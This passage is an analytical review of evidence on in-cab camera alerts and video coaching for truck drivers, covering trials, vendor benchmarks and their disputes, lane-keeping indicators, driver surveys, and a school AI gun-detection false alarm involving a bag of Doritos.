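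The study asked drivers how much they trusted the video's accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average was 7.0 among 12 drivers at Carrier A who had watched a clip and 5.3 among three at Carrier B. These ratings measure trust in the video, not in the warning light. They also cannot show that watching a clip raised anyone's trust, because the study did not compare these drivers with drivers who had not watched one, and relations between managers and drivers were very different at the two companies.

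### The federal field test

FMCSA followed the two-carrier study with a longer test, described in *Onboard Monitoring System Field Operational Test*. The test used devices from SmartDrive, another maker of vehicle cameras, on about 200 vehicles at two trucking fleets and two bus companies, and collected data until May 2015. In 2012 the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, had recommended that FMCSA tell carriers how best to use such systems and review the evidence once the field tests were complete.

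FMCSA's *Performance Assessment of an Onboard Monitoring System for CMV Drivers* (2016) describes two forms of feedback for drivers of commercial motor vehicles, flashing lights in the cab and later coaching by safety managers. The study was designed to find out whether recording events and then coaching drivers improved their driving, not which part of the package worked.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) reports results that Susan Soccolich of the Virginia Tech institute presented in November 2022. The article's figures of seven fleets, 116 vehicles, 354 drivers and 3.8 million miles differ from those on FMCSA's project page. Researchers recorded a month of normal driving, then nine months with monitoring and coaching, then two months without either.

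High-severity events fell by 64% at one fleet and 37% at another during the nine months. In the two months afterwards, the reductions were 73% and 69%, presumably compared with the first month. The improvements are large, and their persistence fits Bell and colleagues' result. However, the trade magazine gives figures for only two of the seven fleets and mentions no control group. One month is also a short baseline for rare events, and about 95% of the recorded events were of low severity.

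Coaching within a week of an event was more effective than sporadic coaching. Prompt feedback may help drivers connect the advice with what they did, but fleets that coach promptly may also be better managed in other ways. If promptness did help, it is unclear whether this was because the driver watched a recent clip or because the supervisor was paying attention.

### Separating the video from the conversation

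Drivers in these trials who saw a clip usually also met privately with a supervisor who knew what they had done, and some may have feared for their jobs. Bell and colleagues did not know how supervisors ran the meetings or what rewards and penalties the companies used. The supervisors also got extra attention from the vendor, which held a conference call for them every two weeks. Any of these factors could have produced the improvement without the video.

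Some evidence suggests that video is not essential. Bell and colleagues mention three studies, published between 2003 and 2008, in which workers received sounds, lights or summary reports about their driving without coaching by a supervisor. All three reported at least some improvement. *Effects of a Non-video Onboard Monitoring System* describes a before-and-after evaluation of 20 trucks from one fleet, in which drivers received immediate feedback and managers received summary reports. Studies of this kind can show whether monitoring works without video, but not how much video would have added.

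The trials also measured driving, which is a poor guide to trust. At Carrier B, drivers were suspicious enough of the cameras to block them, yet recorded events fell by half. Neither Bell and colleagues nor Hickman and Hanowski tested whether supervisors accepted correct detections and rejected mistaken ones.

Even if the video helped in these trials, it might help less with current cameras, because their clips come from the same footage the software analysed. In Bell and colleagues' trial and the two-carrier study, a motion sensor triggered the recording. NIOSH points out that a driver who brakes hard may have made the safest choice and avoided a crash, and a clip can quickly show this.

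A trial could separate the video from the conversation by randomly assigning sites to four groups with the same cameras, lights and disciplinary rules:

| | No meeting | Meeting with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Driver does not see the clip | Lights only | Supervisor describes the event from a written report |
| Driver sees the clip | Driver watches it alone | Driver and supervisor watch it together |

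Bell and colleagues had a lights-only group and a group that watched clips with a supervisor. Testing the effect of the clips also requires a group that meets a supervisor but sees no clip. Its meetings should be as long, as frequent and as prompt as the video group's. If its drivers improved as much as those in the video group, the clips would have added nothing to coaching. The federal field test gave drivers lights and coaching together, so its results do not allow this comparison.

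The same people should check the events for all four groups before any meetings. Otherwise, supervisors without clips might raise more wrongly flagged events with their drivers, and researchers could not separate the effect of showing drivers a clip from the effect of using clips to screen events. Researchers could test screening separately by having some supervisors choose events from clips and others from written reports.

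Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 7% of sampled clips were severe after coaching without video and 6% after coaching with it. Even if every clip were independent, each group would need about 9,500 clips for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Clips from the same driver or site tend to be similar, so the number needed could be several times higher, and the trial would need many more than 20 sites.

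Researchers could also measure supervisors' trust by planting events known to be mistaken in their inboxes, some with clips and some without, and counting how many the supervisors upheld. The researchers would have to remove the planted events before they reached a driver's record.

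## How accurate deployed alerts are and what drivers do with them

Whether drivers trust a warning system too much or too little depends on how often the system is right. Camera makers publish accuracy figures for their own products, but independent measurements are rare. The main ones for truck cameras come from test tracks, where researchers know exactly what the driver did and can count what the camera missed. These tests are much less useful for measuring false alarms in ordinary driving.

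### Three cameras on one windscreen

In spring 2023, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested truck cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023, *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing*). Motive paid for the work and chose the six driver behaviours to test. The researchers mounted all three cameras in one truck, which one man drove on a closed track. He performed each behaviour 39 times, in daylight, twilight and darkness, and the researchers rotated the cameras through three positions on the windscreen.

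| Behaviour | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% |
| Texting with the phone held up | 92% | 47% | 18% |
| Texting with the phone in the lap | 53% | 15% | 8% |
| Following about one second behind a car | 67% | 18% | 28% |
| Rolling through a stop sign at 15 mph | 77% | 0% | Alert withdrawn |
| No seat belt | 100% | Alert not enabled | 100% |

(The percentages are the share of trials with a correct in-cab alert.)

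Lighting had a large effect on how often the cameras gave alerts. Lytx's camera gave an alert for 73% of phone calls in daylight and for none at night or in twilight. Samsara's rate fell from 53% by day to 33% at night. Motive's was 100% both by day and at night, but its camera caught only 40% of lap texting at night.

Some of the missing alerts may be due to the systems' settings rather than a failure to detect tailgating. Samsara's alert required 15 seconds at a following distance of 1.0 second, and Motive's required ten seconds at the same distance. The researchers based their test on a distance of 1.07 seconds, so a slight drift could have put the truck outside both limits. Settings don't explain the missing Lytx alerts, because Lytx required only four seconds at a distance of 1.5 seconds and its alert still failed to sound in 72% of trials.

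Alert speed also varied. For phone calls and texting with the phone held up, Motive's alerts came on average about seven seconds before Lytx's. A truck at 50 mph travels more than 500 feet in that time. The report lists identical average times for the two tasks, which looks like a copying error. Camden and colleagues caution that a faster alert isn't necessarily better, because customers adjust the thresholds when drivers complain about too many alerts.

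In all 39 trials, the driver was a white man with glasses and the track was dry, so the trials are closer to repeated measurements of one case than to a sample of 39 drivers.

### What reached the supervisor

The researchers also checked each company's dashboard, the website where supervisors review events. Samsara's camera detected 47% of the texting trials with the phone held up, but in two thirds of those, the alert sounded in the cab and never appeared on the dashboard. Motive's and Lytx's cameras warned the driver about the seat belt every time, but 82% of those trials did not appear on the dashboard. Every trial of Motive's tailgating alert appeared on the dashboard, but the driver heard a warning in only 67% of them.

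These gaps may be deliberate, since each company decides which alerts to pass on. But they mean a supervisor cannot tell from the dashboard how often drivers hear alerts or how many of those alerts are wrong.

The second part of the project was an online survey of 188 commercial drivers, some of whom also coached others. They rated silent video clips, still images and recorded alerts from the three systems, which appeared under code names. About 71% agreed that Motive's daytime video was of good quality, compared with 70% for Lytx and 61% for Samsara. For night-time video, the figures were 64% for Motive, 46% for Lytx and 31% for Samsara. In their comments, drivers most often mentioned blur and whether they could see details such as the lettering on a stop sign. They wanted alerts loud enough to hear over cab noise, and several preferred a polite reminder to an order.

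The survey had no questions about whether the alerts were accurate or whether drivers trusted them, so it provides no evidence that clips make trust better calibrated. It does suggest clips are harder to check at night, when two of the three cameras also missed more phone calls.

### The dispute over false alarms

Lytx objected that the test counted only how often a camera caught a behaviour. The company's Jim Brady pointed out in Fleet Maintenance's *All AI dashcams the true winner in technology comparison study* (2023) that a camera can score well by giving more alerts of every kind, including wrong ones. Virginia Tech replied that it had seen no false alerts, but that measuring them properly would require a different protocol.

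The lack of false alarms is weak evidence that the cameras rarely raise them, because the driver was misbehaving in every trial and the cameras had few chances to wrongly flag safe driving. Even if each of a camera's 234 trials had included one safe moment, finding no false alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.3%. At that rate, the hypothetical detector from the first section, which catches 95% of dangers when one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, would have a predictive value of only about 7%. The test therefore doesn't show whether a camera's alerts would be nearly all true or nearly all false.

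Lytx had switched off its stop-sign alert for all customers because it gave too many false alerts, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. If it had still been on, it might have scored very well on the track despite its false alerts. Lytx's own figure is that at least 95% of its alerts are correct in real driving.

*Motive Countersues Samsara Over Intellectual Property Claims* (Lockridge, 2024) lists Samsara's objections, which covered both this test and another that Motive had commissioned. Samsara alleged that testers ignored false positives, used inconsistent settings and turned off its "Mobile Usage" feature while testing phone detection. If that feature was off in the Virginia Tech trials, Samsara's phone results measured only its separate detection of inattention. Camden and colleagues say they confirmed with each vendor that the relevant alerts were working, but they learned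 afterwards that Samsara's seat-belt alert was not.

In 2026 an arbitrator awarded Samsara damages and a permanent injunction over Motive's use of the Virginia Tech results, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Latest in Motive vs. Samsara legal saga* (2026). According to a notice on Motive's product page, *AI Dashcam*, the arbitrator found that Motive's claim of being "three-to-four times more successful, accurate and speedy" than Samsara was literally false. Motive has stopped using the study. The arbitrator's reasoning is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which flaw decided the case. The finding concerned Motive's advertising. Virginia Tech's counts still describe what three cameras did on one track in 2023, but they are a poor basis for ranking the companies' current products.

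### A later camera and harder tests

Virginia Tech tested a camera from another maker, Nauto, in late 2024. *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025) reports much better results for phone use than the 2023 results. In a heavy truck, the camera gave an alert in every trial of calling, texting, lap texting and driving without a seat belt, and in 95% of rolling stops. It detected close following in only half of the trials. As before, the test used one driver and the sponsor chose the tasks, but this time the camera stayed in one position. Easier conditions may therefore explain part of the improvement, but the test shows that a camera can reliably detect even lap texting on a track.

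The Nauto test also included collision warnings, which the 2023 test did not. A smaller vehicle approached a stopped inflatable car, a dummy motorcycle and a dummy pedestrian with moving limbs. During the day, the camera warned the driver in at least 80% of trials for each task. At night, it did so in 50% or fewer, and it never warned an attentive driver approaching the pedestrian. For the car, alerts came an average of 2.0 seconds before the vehicle would have reached it, or 2.5 seconds if the driver was texting. Depending on the task, 7% to 25% of alerts came too late for the driver to swerve.

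Safety systems that do well in standard tests may not do as well in slightly different situations. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports on four new cars whose automatic brakes prevented collisions in standard intersection tests. When another vehicle turned into their path, three of the four crashed. These tests covered braking, not alerts, but makers of warning systems have the same incentive to tune their products to known tests.

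To measure predictive value, researchers would need a random sample of alerts from ordinary driving and reviewers who did not work for the vendor. About 400 alerts would give an estimate accurate to within five percentage points, provided the footage was clear enough to settle each case. Finding events the system missed would take much longer, because reviewers would have to watch hours of driving without alerts.

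### When lane-keeping systems stay silent

Warning systems are silent for most of a journey, and drivers learn to take the silence as a sign that all is well. Cars with lane-keeping assistance also give an explicit sign, a dashboard symbol that shows whether the system has detected the lane markings. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines how far drivers can rely on that symbol, using 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of real driving in 13 Toyota, Lexus, Hyundai and Honda models.

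The researchers compared three imperfect signals: the symbol, the confidence of a second camera fixed to the windscreen, and whether the driver steered hard in the next three seconds. They had no access to what each car's own camera detected and no second-by-second labels of the markings, so they used a statistical model to estimate each signal's accuracy from how often the signals agreed. Doctors use the same method to assess diagnostic tests when none is definitive.

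By this estimate, the markings were hard to perceive in 13% of seconds, and the symbol showed "not detected" in only 47% of those. That second share was 79% for Honda and about 45% for the other two, although the Honda data came from a single model. In half of the periods when the second camera had low confidence for at least two seconds, the symbol never changed. When it did change, it usually changed immediately, so a driver who had seen no change after a second or two was unlikely to get a late warning.

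The symbol was also often wrong when it showed "not detected". Only 30% of those displays came when the markings were hard to perceive. "Detected" was right 92% of the time, but a driver who ignored the symbol and always assumed that the system could see the lane would have been right 87% of the time.

Yang and colleagues deliberately used difficult drives. On easier roads, the lack of a warning would seem even more trustworthy. If the markings were hard to perceive in only one second in 100 and the symbol had the same error rates, "detected" would be right 99.4% of the time. The symbol would still miss more than half of those hard seconds, but drivers would rarely encounter one, so months of easy driving could teach them to rely on the symbol.

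Some missed warnings were more dangerous than others. In 78% of the seconds when the symbol showed "detected" but the second camera had low confidence, the driver was already steering, mostly through sharp turns. In the other 22%, or 48 seconds per hour of driving, the driver was applying little force to the wheel. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than when both the symbol and the second camera indicated that the lane was visible, after adjustment for speed, road curvature and car model.

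That last result is less certain than it looks because the position readings came from the second camera, which is noisier when its confidence is low. But the increase was about as large on clear markings and in daylight, where noise should matter less. The second camera also makes mistakes, and if it tends to fail on the same stretches of road as the car's own camera, the symbol catches fewer of the bad seconds than the estimated 47%.

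Drivers did not appear to respond to the symbol. They steered hard 1.65 times as often after "not detected" as after "detected", but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how sharply the road curved. Some drivers may not have noticed the symbol, and others may have learned that most "not detected" displays were wrong. The study did not measure trust. Because drivers saw a symbol instead of the camera's image, the study also cannot show whether a live picture would have helped them notice when the system had lost the lane.

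### Which warnings drivers switch off

Switching a warning off is the clearest way for drivers to reject it, and researchers can observe this without asking them. In autumn 2023, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, sent observers to ten dealerships around Washington, DC, to record the settings of cars that customers brought in for service. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, counted only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts.

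| System | Share switched on |
|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 14% |

In a similar study in 2016, lane systems were on in only 51% of cars. The rise may be due to better design. More systems now steer the car gently back into its lane instead of only sounding a warning, and Cox and colleagues found that drivers were more likely to leave these on. But systems controlled through a settings menu were also on more often than those with a button, so some drivers may not have bothered to turn them off. Rates ranged from 56% to 99% across manufacturers.

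Drivers can reject a warning that is technically correct. Older lane warnings sounded whenever a driver crossed a line without signalling, and many drivers change lanes without signalling. The car detected these crossings correctly, but the drivers had meant to cross and found the noise annoying. In surveys reviewed by Cox and colleagues, annoyance is a main reason drivers turn warnings off. A clip of the crossing would not make such an alert more useful, because the driver already knows about it.

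The 14% figure for audible speed warnings also shows that stated attitudes can be a poor predictor of behaviour. In a separate IIHS survey, more than 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping such a warning on. However, the two groups consisted of different drivers, and when a warning is off, it is unclear whether the driver turned it off or never turned it on.

News reports from August 2026 are less encouraging. *New IAG study* (Hines, 2026) reports that the Australian insurer IAG found 60% of drivers disabling safety systems, while Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) gives a headline figure of 20%. These figures can't be compared directly with the IIHS rates, because the share of drivers who ever switch off any system will be higher than the share of cars with a particular system off on a given day.

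Crash statistics can also understate how much a warning helps the drivers who use it, because some drivers turn it off. Cox and colleagues cite estimates that lane departure warnings reduce the relevant crashes by 3% to 11%. If only half of the equipped cars had the warning on, and their drivers were otherwise like the rest, a 5% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 10% among those with it on.

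### What drivers do after a warning

The largest early field test of a driver-facing warning camera took place in the US between 2002 and 2005. Researchers gave 79 truck drivers a device that used an infrared camera to measure how much of the time their eyes were closed (Hanowski, Blanco and colleagues, 2008, *The Drowsy Driver Warning System Field Operational Test*). A control group of 24 received no warnings. The trucks covered 2.4 million miles. *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues, 2009) found that the drivers who received warnings were less drowsy.

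Drivers who liked the device tended to benefit more from it. They may have acted on its warnings because they trusted it, or liked it because it worked well for them. The prototype could not reliably detect eyes behind glasses, for example, so its accuracy varied from person to person. The test is old, and its results may not apply to current cameras, but neither of Virginia Tech's recent track tests covered drowsiness.

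A more recent study followed truck drivers who received in-cab alerts about slow or stopped traffic on rural interstates in autumn 2023. Roads & Bridges' *Do In-Vehicle Alerts Work?* counts a driver as responding noticeably if the truck slows by more than 5 mph, and predicts that more drivers will respond as false alarms become rarer. The prediction is plausible and fits the laboratory results on predictive value, but speed records alone cannot confirm it. Drivers who slow down may have spotted the queue before the alert sounded, while others may keep their speed because they missed the alert, dismissed it as false, or saw that the road ahead was clear.

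A comparison with drivers who get no alert solves part of this problem. A fleet could first record detections without alerting drivers, then turn the alerts on and compare how drivers behave after a detection in each period. The difference would show how much the alerts changed driving on average, but not why a particular driver ignored one.

Falling alert counts are just as hard to interpret. Jeff Mendenhall of Foundation Building Materials, an American distributor, told Fleet Maintenance that Samsara's driver-facing cameras had detected 800 events from 300 drivers. After the company reminded drivers that they could lose their jobs, alerts fell to zero within three days. The drivers may have stopped using their phones, or some may have learned to keep them out of the camera's view. Either way, they were responding to the threat of dismissal, so the drop is not evidence of whether they believed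 the alerts.

Video could help researchers answer some of these questions even if drivers never watch it. Road footage would show whether there was a hazard, and cab footage would show whether the driver checked the road after the alert or did nothing. Researchers would still have to ask the drivers who did nothing whether they had distrusted the alert, failed to hear it or been too busy to act.

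## What drivers and supervisors say about alerts and video

Driving records can show that a driver did not respond to an alert, but not whether the driver disbelieved it, missed it or was tired of hearing it, so researchers have to ask. Their interviews and surveys also show that drivers and supervisors value video for different reasons, and that drivers disagree among themselves about being filmed.

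### What managers gain from a clip

*Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* (Hazarika, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 25 managers and follow-up with drivers about how safety technology affects driving. It concludes that video moves coaching "from debate to diagnosis" because drivers can see what happened instead of relying on memory.

Supply Chain Now's *When Safety Technologies Backfire and How Managers Can Prevent It*, a summary produced with the journal that published the study, reports that the more successful managers ask the driver to describe what happened and then compare that account with the footage. The order is sensible because a driver who speaks first provides evidence that did not come from the camera. These managers also admit when a warning was false, which makes them more credible in later coaching.

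But an alert isn't necessarily right just because the driver stops disputing it. A driver may give in because the clip plainly shows a phone, or because the person showing the clip can also issue a formal warning. The manager saves time either way and may not know why the driver gave in. Researchers could ask drivers in private whether they really agreed, and have someone else check the clips.

Hazarika and colleagues also warn that drivers can become numb to constant alerts. Some disable the alerts or cover the inward-facing camera. Other drivers rely on the truck to correct their mistakes and become less attentive. Clips might help numb drivers by showing them why an alert sounded, but would do little about overreliance, since the system saves no clip when it gives no alert. The warning about overreliance mainly concerns features that take over part of the driving, such as automatic braking,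 so it may apply less to a camera that only gives alerts.

### Bus drivers who watched their own gaze

*Transit drivers’ reflections on the benefits and harms of eye tracking technology* (Murphy, Grame and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten bus drivers who had volunteered through a city transit agency. Each driver wore eye-tracking glasses while driving an out-of-service bus, then watched the recording with a marker showing where they had looked. The researchers asked when such recordings would be useful, who would benefit and whom they might harm.

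Drivers suggested using the recordings to train novices, to show managers what the job involves and to settle who was at fault in a crash. One pointed out that ordinary training videos don't show what the driver was looking at. Another worried that a recording "could be used against you" in court.

Murphy and colleagues noticed that drivers treated the gaze data as objective, although it contains measurement and calibration errors. Even after calibration, the glasses had an expected error of half a degree, or about 45 centimetres at 50 metres. That is enough to move the marker from a pedestrian to the empty road beside them. A driver can also look straight at a pedestrian without noticing them.

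The interviews suggest that people may take an annotation, such as the marker, for a fact. However, everyone saw the marker, so the interviews can't show whether plain video would have seemed just as objective. The drivers also had no accusation to dispute, unlike a driver whose supervisor has called a meeting about a clip.

### Monitoring by employers and by the authorities

Australian truck drivers were more positive about monitoring when their employer did the monitoring. Casey, Miles-Johnson and Stevens (2025) interviewed 36 drivers and eight managers about fatigue for *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*. Transport companies and representative bodies texted invitations, and more people volunteered after two industry podcasts discussed the research. The questions covered attitudes to fatigue, the people and pressures that influence drivers, and what might change drivers'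 intention to obey fatigue laws.

Of the 44 participants, 28 spoke positively about electronic monitoring as a way to reduce fatigue risk, because managers could watch for fatigue in real time and support drivers. One driver said it could also "hold the company to account", since the records might expose a manager who pressed drivers to skip rest. Nobody raised privacy concerns.

By contrast, 23 participants opposed roadside cameras that record when each truck passes. The authorities can use these times to check whether a driver took the required seven-hour break. One driver described tired colleagues who put off resting until they had passed the cameras to avoid a penalty, so the cameras can encourage dangerous driving even when they record the times correctly.

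These findings suggest that drivers judge monitoring partly by what happens to the data. They are weaker evidence about event clips, because the electronic monitoring included work diaries, location tracking and speed records as well as eye-monitoring devices. Employers also helped recruit the participants, which may have attracted drivers on good terms with their employers. Because the interviews were about fatigue, the lack of privacy complaints doesn't mean that drivers had none.

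### Does tolerance of errors mean overtrust?

In *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment*, Patibandla and Greer (2025) surveyed 115 US residents about a hypothetical system that would monitor a driver's eyes, posture, hands and breath alcohol. They recruited respondents through flyers at research labs and through local networks. Just over half had a master's degree or doctorate, so the sample was not typical of drivers.

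On average, respondents rated how much they would trust the accuracy of a drunk-driving detection system at 3.03 out of 5. About 30% would be comfortable with a false-positive rate of 10%, while 24% wanted no false positives. For missed cases of drunk driving, 41% wanted the system to have none.

People who trusted the system more tended to accept more false positives and misses. Patibandla and Greer infer that manufacturers who gain trust will face looser demands for accuracy, which would be dangerous if the trust were undeserved.

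The result could reflect informed tolerance, since someone who believes the system catches most drunk drivers may reasonably accept some false alarms in exchange. It could also reflect overtrust, if people excuse errors because they already trust the system. The trade-off between false alarms and misses cannot explain why the same people accepted more of both. They may have been realistic about imperfect machines, or they may have trusted the system more easily because they expected less of it. Respondents also tended to overestimate how automated their own cars were, so some tolerance probably came from misunderstanding the technology.

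The question is also ambiguous, because a false-positive rate of 10% could mean that the system wrongly flags 10% of sober trips or that 10% of its alerts are wrong. If one trip in 1,000 involves a drunk driver, the first meaning would make about 99% of alerts false, even if the system detected every drunk driver. Someone who accepted a 10% rate with the second meaning in mind has not agreed to that many false alerts.

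Researchers could separate informed tolerance from overtrust by telling people how many true and false alerts to expect and then asking again. If those who trusted the system most became much less tolerant, their original answers probably reflected overtrust.

### Exoneration and surveillance

A video clip saves a supervisor an argument and gives the employer proof, and it can also protect a driver from false blame. *Driver attitudes towards Vehicle Safety Technology* (2022), a white paper from the road safety coalition Together for Safer Roads, reports a 2021 survey of 532 professional drivers, some of whom had in-cab cameras. About 21% of those with cameras said footage had cleared them after a crash that was someone else's fault. Nearly 80% were at least somewhat comfortable with the cameras.

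The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) found much less support for driver-facing cameras. Its 2023 report drew on a survey of 2,100 truck drivers (Wendt, 2023, *Research*). The 650 who currently used driver-facing cameras rated their approval of them at an average of 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10 (Bulk Transporter, *ATRI identifies ways carriers can improve driver-facing camera approval*). Road-facing cameras scored 8.19 among their users (Transport Topics, 2023, *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers*). Most drivers evidently objected to having a camera pointed at them rather than to video as such.

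Together for Safer Roads argues that drivers become more comfortable with cameras as they gain experience with them. It found that 13% of camera users were concerned about being monitored at work, compared with 27% of non-users. But the two groups were different people, and the gap may partly reflect drivers who dislike cameras avoiding fleets that install them. Most of ATRI's 650 users of driver-facing cameras evidently still disliked them.

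One of ATRI's respondents explained how accurate footage could hurt a driver. In the respondent's example, another vehicle runs a red light and hits a truck. The road-facing camera shows that the truck had a green light, but the driver-facing camera shows the driver taking a drink at the moment of the crash. The respondent feared that lawyers or the employer would use the second clip to blame the driver. A more accurate detector would not remove this fear, because the dispute is about whether the drink mattered.

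Drivers who had been through litigation involving driver-facing footage viewed the cameras more favorably. Legal experts surveyed by ATRI estimated that such footage exonerated drivers in 49% of cases and proved negligence in 39%, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *How Driver-Facing Cameras Can Help or Hinder Legal Cases and Insurance Claims*.

Drivers also disagreed about how to make the cameras acceptable. Wendt reports that about 19% suggested viewing footage only after a crash, 14% wanted full control of the camera, and 6% would limit cameras to new drivers or those with safety infractions. Another 12% wanted less nitpicking by managers. Most (64%) said safety directors should have access to the footage, and 47% said the driver should.

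Some drivers object to the cameras for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Women rated the cameras' protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did, and some reported sexual harassment by employees who reviewed the footage. One driver said being watched was stressful even when they were doing nothing wrong. In a 2024 survey described in CCJ's *Tampering with technology*, 54% of drivers named driver-facing cameras among the technologies that reduce safety the most.

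Drivers' approval seems to depend on how their employer uses the footage. Approval was 87% higher among drivers whose carriers used it for coaching, training and improving safety programmes than among those whose carriers did none of these, though from a very low base. Huang and Courtney (2005) noted that people accept feedback more readily when they trust its source and that source's motives. Lockridge (2026) reported similar findings from Teletrac Navman, a vendor, in *Driver Trust Can Make or Break the Success of Fleet Safety Technology*. A driver may therefore accept a clip because they trust the supervisor, without believing that the detector is accurate.

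### Fewer clips for supervisors to watch

Supervisors complain that there is too much video. Isaac Instruments' *Reduce Pressure on Fleet Safety Teams* describes safety managers spending time on clips that show no meaningful risk and putting off coaching as a result. Isaac sells software to solve this problem, so it has an interest in emphasising it. But some drivers in ATRI's survey also complained that cameras were too sensitive.

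Isaac's software scores the severity of each event based on traffic, weather and the truck's load, so a rolling stop on an empty rural road counts for less than one in a busy city. A manager at a fleet testing the software said her company was reviewing "less videos, but also more impactful videos", according to Transport Topics' *Isaac Harnesses AI to Better Evaluate Driver Safety* (2025). In October 2026, Isaac announced configurable warnings that should further reduce video reviews (Roberto, 2026, *Isaac aims to cut managers' workloads with AI*).

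Other vendors are automating coaching as well. Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching* (2026) describes video avatars from Samsara and Motive that give drivers personal feedback. Netradyne, another camera maker, says its new AI agents start and carry out follow-up themselves (Lockridge, 2026, *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response to In-Cab Camera*). A driver could therefore be coached about an event that no supervisor has watched.

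Unlike Motive's confidence score, a severity score does not estimate whether the event really happened. If software mistakes a wallet for a phone in heavy traffic, the false event may rank as severe and go to the top of the supervisor's list.

Filtering alerts for accuracy before supervisors see them can also widen the gap between supervisors' and drivers' impressions of the same detector. Suppose a fleet's cameras give 1,000 in-cab alerts, of which 300 are true, and the software passes 280 true events and 70 false ones to supervisors. Then 80% of the alerts supervisors see are true, compared with 30% of those drivers hear. Supervisors may therefore think that drivers who call the alerts unreliable are making excuses.

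Some systems contact the supervisor only when a driver repeats a behaviour. This saves time and gives drivers a chance to correct themselves, but repetition is weak evidence that the alerts are correct. If a driver's sunglasses regularly trigger false alerts, the system may report that driver before someone who occasionally uses a phone.

The fleets' results cannot show whether screening works. Dohrn Transfer, a carrier that uses Samsara's system, told Transport Topics that its accidents fell by 15% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the cameras contributed, let alone sending supervisors fewer events.

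### What people cannot report

In a survey by Together for Safer Roads, 27% of camera users recalled avoiding a crash because of an alert. They may be right, but they cannot know what would have happened without the alert. In Song and Wolfe's second experiment, drivers who could see the road found hazards just as well without a warning. The 21% in the survey who said footage had cleared them are easier to believe, because being cleared is a definite event. However, that figure leaves out drivers whom footage helped to blame.

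Supervisors cannot reliably report a detector's accuracy either, because they seldom see its misses or the false alarms that software has filtered out.

People's accounts of their own behaviour can be just as unreliable. Drivers may not admit to covering a camera, particularly if they think their employer will see the answer. The insurance institute's figures for audible speed warnings also suggest that drivers' stated willingness to use a warning is a poor predictor of whether they leave it on.

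ATRI is now collecting safety records as well as opinions. Its new study will examine how driver-facing cameras affect safety and operations (Lockridge, 2026, *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study*). The survey is for carriers that have fully deployed the cameras, and ATRI is asking them for data from before and after deployment (CDLLife, 2026, *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles*). The survey would miss carriers that tried the cameras and stopped using them, which may have had worse results.

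FleetOwner's *ATRI launches surveys on onboard safety technology adoption among carriers and drivers* (2026) reports that ATRI is also repeating its 2023 surveys of carriers and drivers on safety technology. If approval has risen, drivers may have changed their minds, or those who disliked the technology may have left the industry. ATRI could distinguish between these explanations by surveying the same drivers again.

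None of these interviews or surveys compared how people judged the same alerts with and without a clip, so they cannot show whether clips make people more accurate or only more confident.

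## Incidents in which a reviewer had the image

Unlike surveys and driving records, incident reports can trace a single alert from the detector to the people who acted on it. The best-documented cases involve software that searches school security footage for guns. Its reviewers judge alerts about other people, as fleet supervisors do, but they have seconds to decide, and a mistake can send armed police to a child. Amazon drivers' disputes over in-van cameras are closer to trucking, but there is much less public documentation of them.

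A false alarm can lead to action against someone even after a person has looked at the image. The image may mislead the reviewer, the reviewer's correction may not reach the people who act, or an organisation's rules may require action whatever the image shows.

### Doritos in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland when the school's Omnilert system flagged a possible gun. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the role of Omnilert's staff.

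| Time | Who saw or received the alert | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Judged that the image resembled a gun and forwarded it |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol officer | Arrived to look for "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

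Police handcuffed and searched Allen and found no gun. He and three friends sued in November 2026. In their complaint, as described by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, they allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed all four. They also allege that the officers had not seen the cancellation.

People who saw the image disagreed about what it showed. Omnilert's spokesman told The Banner that it "closely resembled a gun being held" and that most people would still think so, even knowing that it was not a gun. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. Both have an interest in the answer. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot show it to people who don't know about the alert and see what they make of it.

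The district reviewers' judgment is better evidence because they made it before anyone was harmed. They rejected the alert within two minutes, so a careful viewer could apparently tell that it was false. Omnilert had sent them the image, a short video and the camera's location, and it is unclear which of these led them to reject the alert.

The principal also had visual evidence. According to The Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in another text message. The inspector general found that using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could cause someone to miss that message. The principal reported noticing it only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the grounds.

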